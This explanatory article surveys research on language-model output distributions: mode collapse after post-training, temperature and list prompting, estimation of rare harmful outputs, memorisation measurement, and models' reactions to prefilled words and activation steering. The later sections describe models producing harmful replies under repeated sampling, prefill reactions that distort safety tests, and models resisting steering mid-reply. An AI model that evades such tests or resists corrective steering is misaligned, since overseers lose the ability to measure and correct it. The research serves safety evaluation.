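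West and Potts (2025) later ran a controlled comparison in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They asked base Llama 3.1 models and four post-trained versions of each for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each model. The base models' answers were not perfectly even, but the post-trained models' answers were at least about ten times further from an even spread, and all the post-trained models favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

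When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the post-trained ones covered the range better but avoided repeats. Their lists most often had no repeated numbers, which happens by chance in only about one in 650 lists. Random lists usually have about three repeats, and so did the base models' lists.

Predictability is costly in games where an opponent can exploit it. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors, and a hiding game with seven places to hide, against a program that read their probabilities before each move. These are the percentages of rounds won minus the percentages lost, for the models with 70 billion parameters:

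| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hiding game |
|---|---|---|
| perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu 3, trained on example replies | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu 3, trained with DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu 3, full training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In the same study, people compared four-line poems on four everyday topics. The base model won all four contests for originality and none for pleasantness. One post-trained model wrote five poems about coffee with only two different opening lines, "Rich aroma fills the air" and "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". The contests covered only 60 poems, so they are weaker evidence than the number tests.

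### Raters' taste for the typical

Zhang and colleagues (2025), who devised a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling, attribute the loss of variety to the people who rate replies. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), their idea of *typicality bias* is that raters systematically prefer familiar text to novel alternatives, so even a perfect training algorithm would learn to produce familiar text.

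The formula for ideal reward training shows how a mild taste could have a large effect. Suppose several replies are equally good, but raters add a bonus of α × ln(original probability) to the reward. The formula multiplies the original probability by exp(r / β), which gives:

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/β)

If α is four times β, training raises every probability to the fifth power. Five equally good jokes that started at 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent would end up at about 64, 26, 8, 2 and 0.3 per cent.

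The poetry contests fit this account loosely, since readers' overall preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and at −0.08 with originality. The account also fits text-davinci-002, since OpenAI used human ratings to choose which samples to train it on. But pleasant and typical are different qualities, and the account doesn't explain why a model should settle on 97.

### Why a higher temperature only partly helps

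Raising the temperature may not undo post-training, even if post-training only sharpened the distribution, because the formula sharpens whole replies, whereas temperature acts on one token at a time. Post-training can also push good alternatives down towards the probability of nonsense.

Suppose a model has to name a number from 0 to 10. It gives "7" a logit of 16, each of the other ten numbers a logit of 12, and each of 100,000 useless tokens a logit of 0.

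| Next token | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 83.7% | 24.8% | 2.8% |
| each other number | 1.5% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| all useless tokens together | 0.9% | 57.9% | 93.4% |

When the temperature rises, nearly all the probability that "7" loses goes to useless tokens. West and Potts found the same pattern in real models. They raised each post-trained model's temperature until its next-token entropy at least matched the base model's, but its numbers were still less evenly spread than the base model's because much of the extra randomness produced invalid answers. Janus found that a temperature of 1.4 made little difference to the answer about bugs, while 1.9 soon made it incoherent.

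A mask that allows only the eleven valid answers solves the problem for numbers. With the mask in place, a temperature of 4 lowers "7" to 21 per cent and raises each of the others to 8 per cent. But nobody can list every good next word in a story. Janus also points out that some tokens, such as the second half of a word, ought to be nearly certain, so choosing which probabilities to flatten would require understanding the text.

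### Asking for several answers

Verbalized Sampling changes the request instead. The user asks the model for, for example, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, and software then picks one according to those probabilities. The model writes the probabilities as ordinary text, so they needn't match its token probabilities, and the method works without access to logits. The idea is that a model tends to give a very typical joke when asked for one, but a varied list when asked for a range of jokes. Zhang and colleagues reported 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as with an ordinary request.

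Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested this on simple questions with many possible answers. The table gives coverage of those answers, in per cent, when the models could list up to 100:

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| list of answers | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| list of answers with probabilities | 93.8 | 87.2 |
| list of answers, requested in the system prompt | 83.0 | 76.3 |
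| original Verbalized Sampling prompt | 89.3 | 77.6 |

Asking for probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in the other, but the position of the request mattered more. This doesn't contradict the results for creative writing, because listing answers to simple questions is a different task from writing varied stories.

Other researchers change the training. *PRISM* (2026) describes recent reinforcement learning methods that reward rare outcomes or add a bonus for diversity. It also warns that training on more solutions to each problem isn't enough if the model still relies mainly on one approach. This lack of variety affects maths as well as fiction, because sampling more attempts helps less when they all use the same approach.

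Mode collapse looks like a stable habit in how a model answers ordinary requests, but the model has not necessarily lost the ability to vary its answers. Janus got a fairly even spread of random numbers from text-davinci-002 by having it imitate a program that runs Python code. A prompt with varied examples could also prevent the collapse. Which number the model favours depends more on context than the collapse does. A completely different prompt often changed the top number, but the model was just as confident in the new one.

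### Behaviour too rare to see in tests

Developers often test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, but a popular service may answer billions a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much a small test can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. They first took one greedy reply to each request and then drew 10,000 replies at a temperature of 1.

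| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An AI judge labelled the harmful replies, and even a very accurate judge can distort such figures. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, a request with no harmful replies would have a 63 per cent chance of appearing in the last column.

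Drawing 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They drew replies from an altered version of the model that writes harmful ones more often, then corrected for the alteration. Each harmful reply counts as its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it:

estimate = average of (original probability / altered probability), counting safe replies as 0

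Suppose the original model writes a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model writes it once in five. Each occurrence from the altered model gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2, or 0.0005. If 100 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, the estimated rate for the original model is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would include no harmful ones 95 per cent of the time.

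This method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It needs the original model's probability for every token in replies that another version of the model wrote, so outsiders can't use it on a service that returns only text.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to measure much rarer events in tiny models with one to four layers. They estimated how often a chosen token would become the model's top prediction when the input was a random sequence of tokens. They used about 4.3 billion runs to establish the true rates, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

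Their importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token. Their main alternative, *extrapolation*, works without finding any. It splits the model's final activations from each run into two parts, recombines parts from different runs, and counts how many of the combinations would produce the token. With 65,536 runs, there are about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

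Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's tests, and both beat simple counting. But many estimates were exactly zero, so they adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to the true rates, which nobody would know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation overestimated their probabilities. Parulekar and Liu treated extrapolation as the stronger competitor to their own method.

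Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event in steps. If there are nine thresholds, and one in ten of the activations that reach each threshold passes it, the final probability is one in a billion, but no step requires finding anything rarer than one in ten. The method's estimates were less biased than extrapolation's but more scattered from token to token. They suggest that safety auditors may still prefer a method that overestimates the risk, since missing a catastrophic failure is worse than a false alarm.

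All these tests covered single tokens from tiny models, so they give little evidence of how well such methods would work for something like a dangerous plan from a leading model.

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Probabilities can also be extrapolated across requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, measured how likely each request was to produce a particular unwanted output. A larger set of requests usually contains a riskier worst case, and the researchers found that the worst-case probability grows predictably. If p is the probability for the riskiest of n requests, −ln(−ln p) rises roughly linearly with ln n. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extended it to larger n.

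For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of requests, the riskiest of 10,000 should have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts for the riskiest request were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

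An estimate within a factor of ten can show whether a behaviour is likely to appear at all, but it can't set a precise limit. Most of the misuse tests also measured the probability of one specific sentence, although a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies, the method predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time, and was right in 75 per cent of cases.

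The forecasts assume that future requests resemble the test requests, but Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude. The risk of a single request therefore depends heavily on context, while the pattern across many similar requests is more stable. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment, which replay realistic traffic, become less informative as events get rarer.

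### Memorised text

Probabilities can also reveal text that a model has memorised but doesn't reproduce in the usual test. That test gives the model 50 tokens from a document in its training data, lets it continue by greedy decoding, and checks whether the next 50 tokens match exactly, so one wrong comma can make a passage fail.

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the passage instead. They count it as extractable if the model would produce it at least once in 1,000 attempts with top-k sampling at k = 40. For a 50-token passage, this requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token, because 0.87 to the power of 50 is about 0.001.

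One example is the passage in *The Great Gatsby* about Tom and Daisy being careless people. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* (2026), a companion page, explains that the greedy continuation from Llama 1 13B ends with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so it isn't an exact match. That continuation has a probability of 14.8 per cent, and the exact text has a probability of 14.3 per cent. All the close matches that the researchers found add up to 71.6 per cent, so the ordinary test would have missed a passage that the model reproduces almost perfectly most of the time.

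The close matches are hard to find because there are far too many possible variants to check. Cooper and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the 20 most probable partial texts at each step. Memorised text is so probable that its variants tend to stay among those 20. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, whereas a reliable estimate from random sampling can take about 100,000 samples. The result is a minimum because the search may miss some variants.

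The table shows how many of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data the model could reproduce under each test. A close match allows up to five token edits.

| Test | Exact match | Close match |
|---|---|---|
| greedy continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Larger models memorised more. The number of extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* rose from 240 for Llama 2 7B to 4,324 for the 70B model, about 39 per cent of the passages tested.

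A high probability could mean only that a passage is easy to predict. To check this, the researchers ran the same tests on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after OLMo 2's training data ended, and the rates stayed close to zero. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) makes this comparison part of the definition by using text from outside the training data to set the threshold. With that control, memorisation is the clearest case here of a lasting effect of training. The prompt still matters because it has to supply the opening words, but those words can't account for 50 more that match the original.

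### Words the model did not choose

Someone steering a model by hand will sometimes force a word that the model would hardly ever have written. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) tested whether Claude could recognise such words as not its own.

In the experiment, researchers prefilled the start of Claude's reply with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", then asked in the next turn whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. In another version, described in a LessWrong post on *emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, the researchers also added a pattern representing "bread" to the activations before the prefilled word. Claude was then more likely to accept the word as intentional, and sometimes gave a reason for it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most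 strongly.

The visible text was the same in both versions, so the difference must have come from the activations. That is good evidence that Claude's answer depended on more than rereading the conversation, but it doesn't show that Claude can detect interference as such. The text contains no record of how "bread" got there, so at most the model can detect that the word fits badly with what came before. Planting the concept should make "bread" a more likely next word, so it may work by removing that mismatch. Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and depends on context.

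Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute separated two reactions to prefilled text. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models flagged the text as not their own, while a conflict with their usual answer mainly affected whether they went back to that answer. In more realistic tests, such as software tasks, the results depended strongly on the dataset, whether the task had succeeded and hidden formatting details. The institute warns that these reactions already distort some safety tests that use prefills.

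Models can also recover from steering mid-reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models off topic by changing their activations throughout the reply. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still active. It did this explicitly in 3.8 per cent of cases, and smaller models did it less often.

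Some of this resistance may be ordinary prediction. After a few sentences that don't answer the question, a correction is a plausible next step, and a return to the topic makes further on-topic text more likely. But McKenzie and colleagues found that recent on-topic words didn't fully explain how the model stayed on topic. They also strengthened the resistance with a prompt and by fine-tuning on examples of self-correction, so both context and training affect it. The resistance protects a model from hostile steering, but it could also interfere with steering meant to make the model safer.

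The rate of 3.8 per cent could arise in two ways. The model might have a 1 per cent chance of writing "wait" at each of about four points in every steered reply, which would be a weak but general tendency. Or it might be almost certain to correct itself in a few kinds of reply and never do so in the rest, so the reaction would depend mostly on context. Reading the probability of "wait" at each position would help distinguish these cases.
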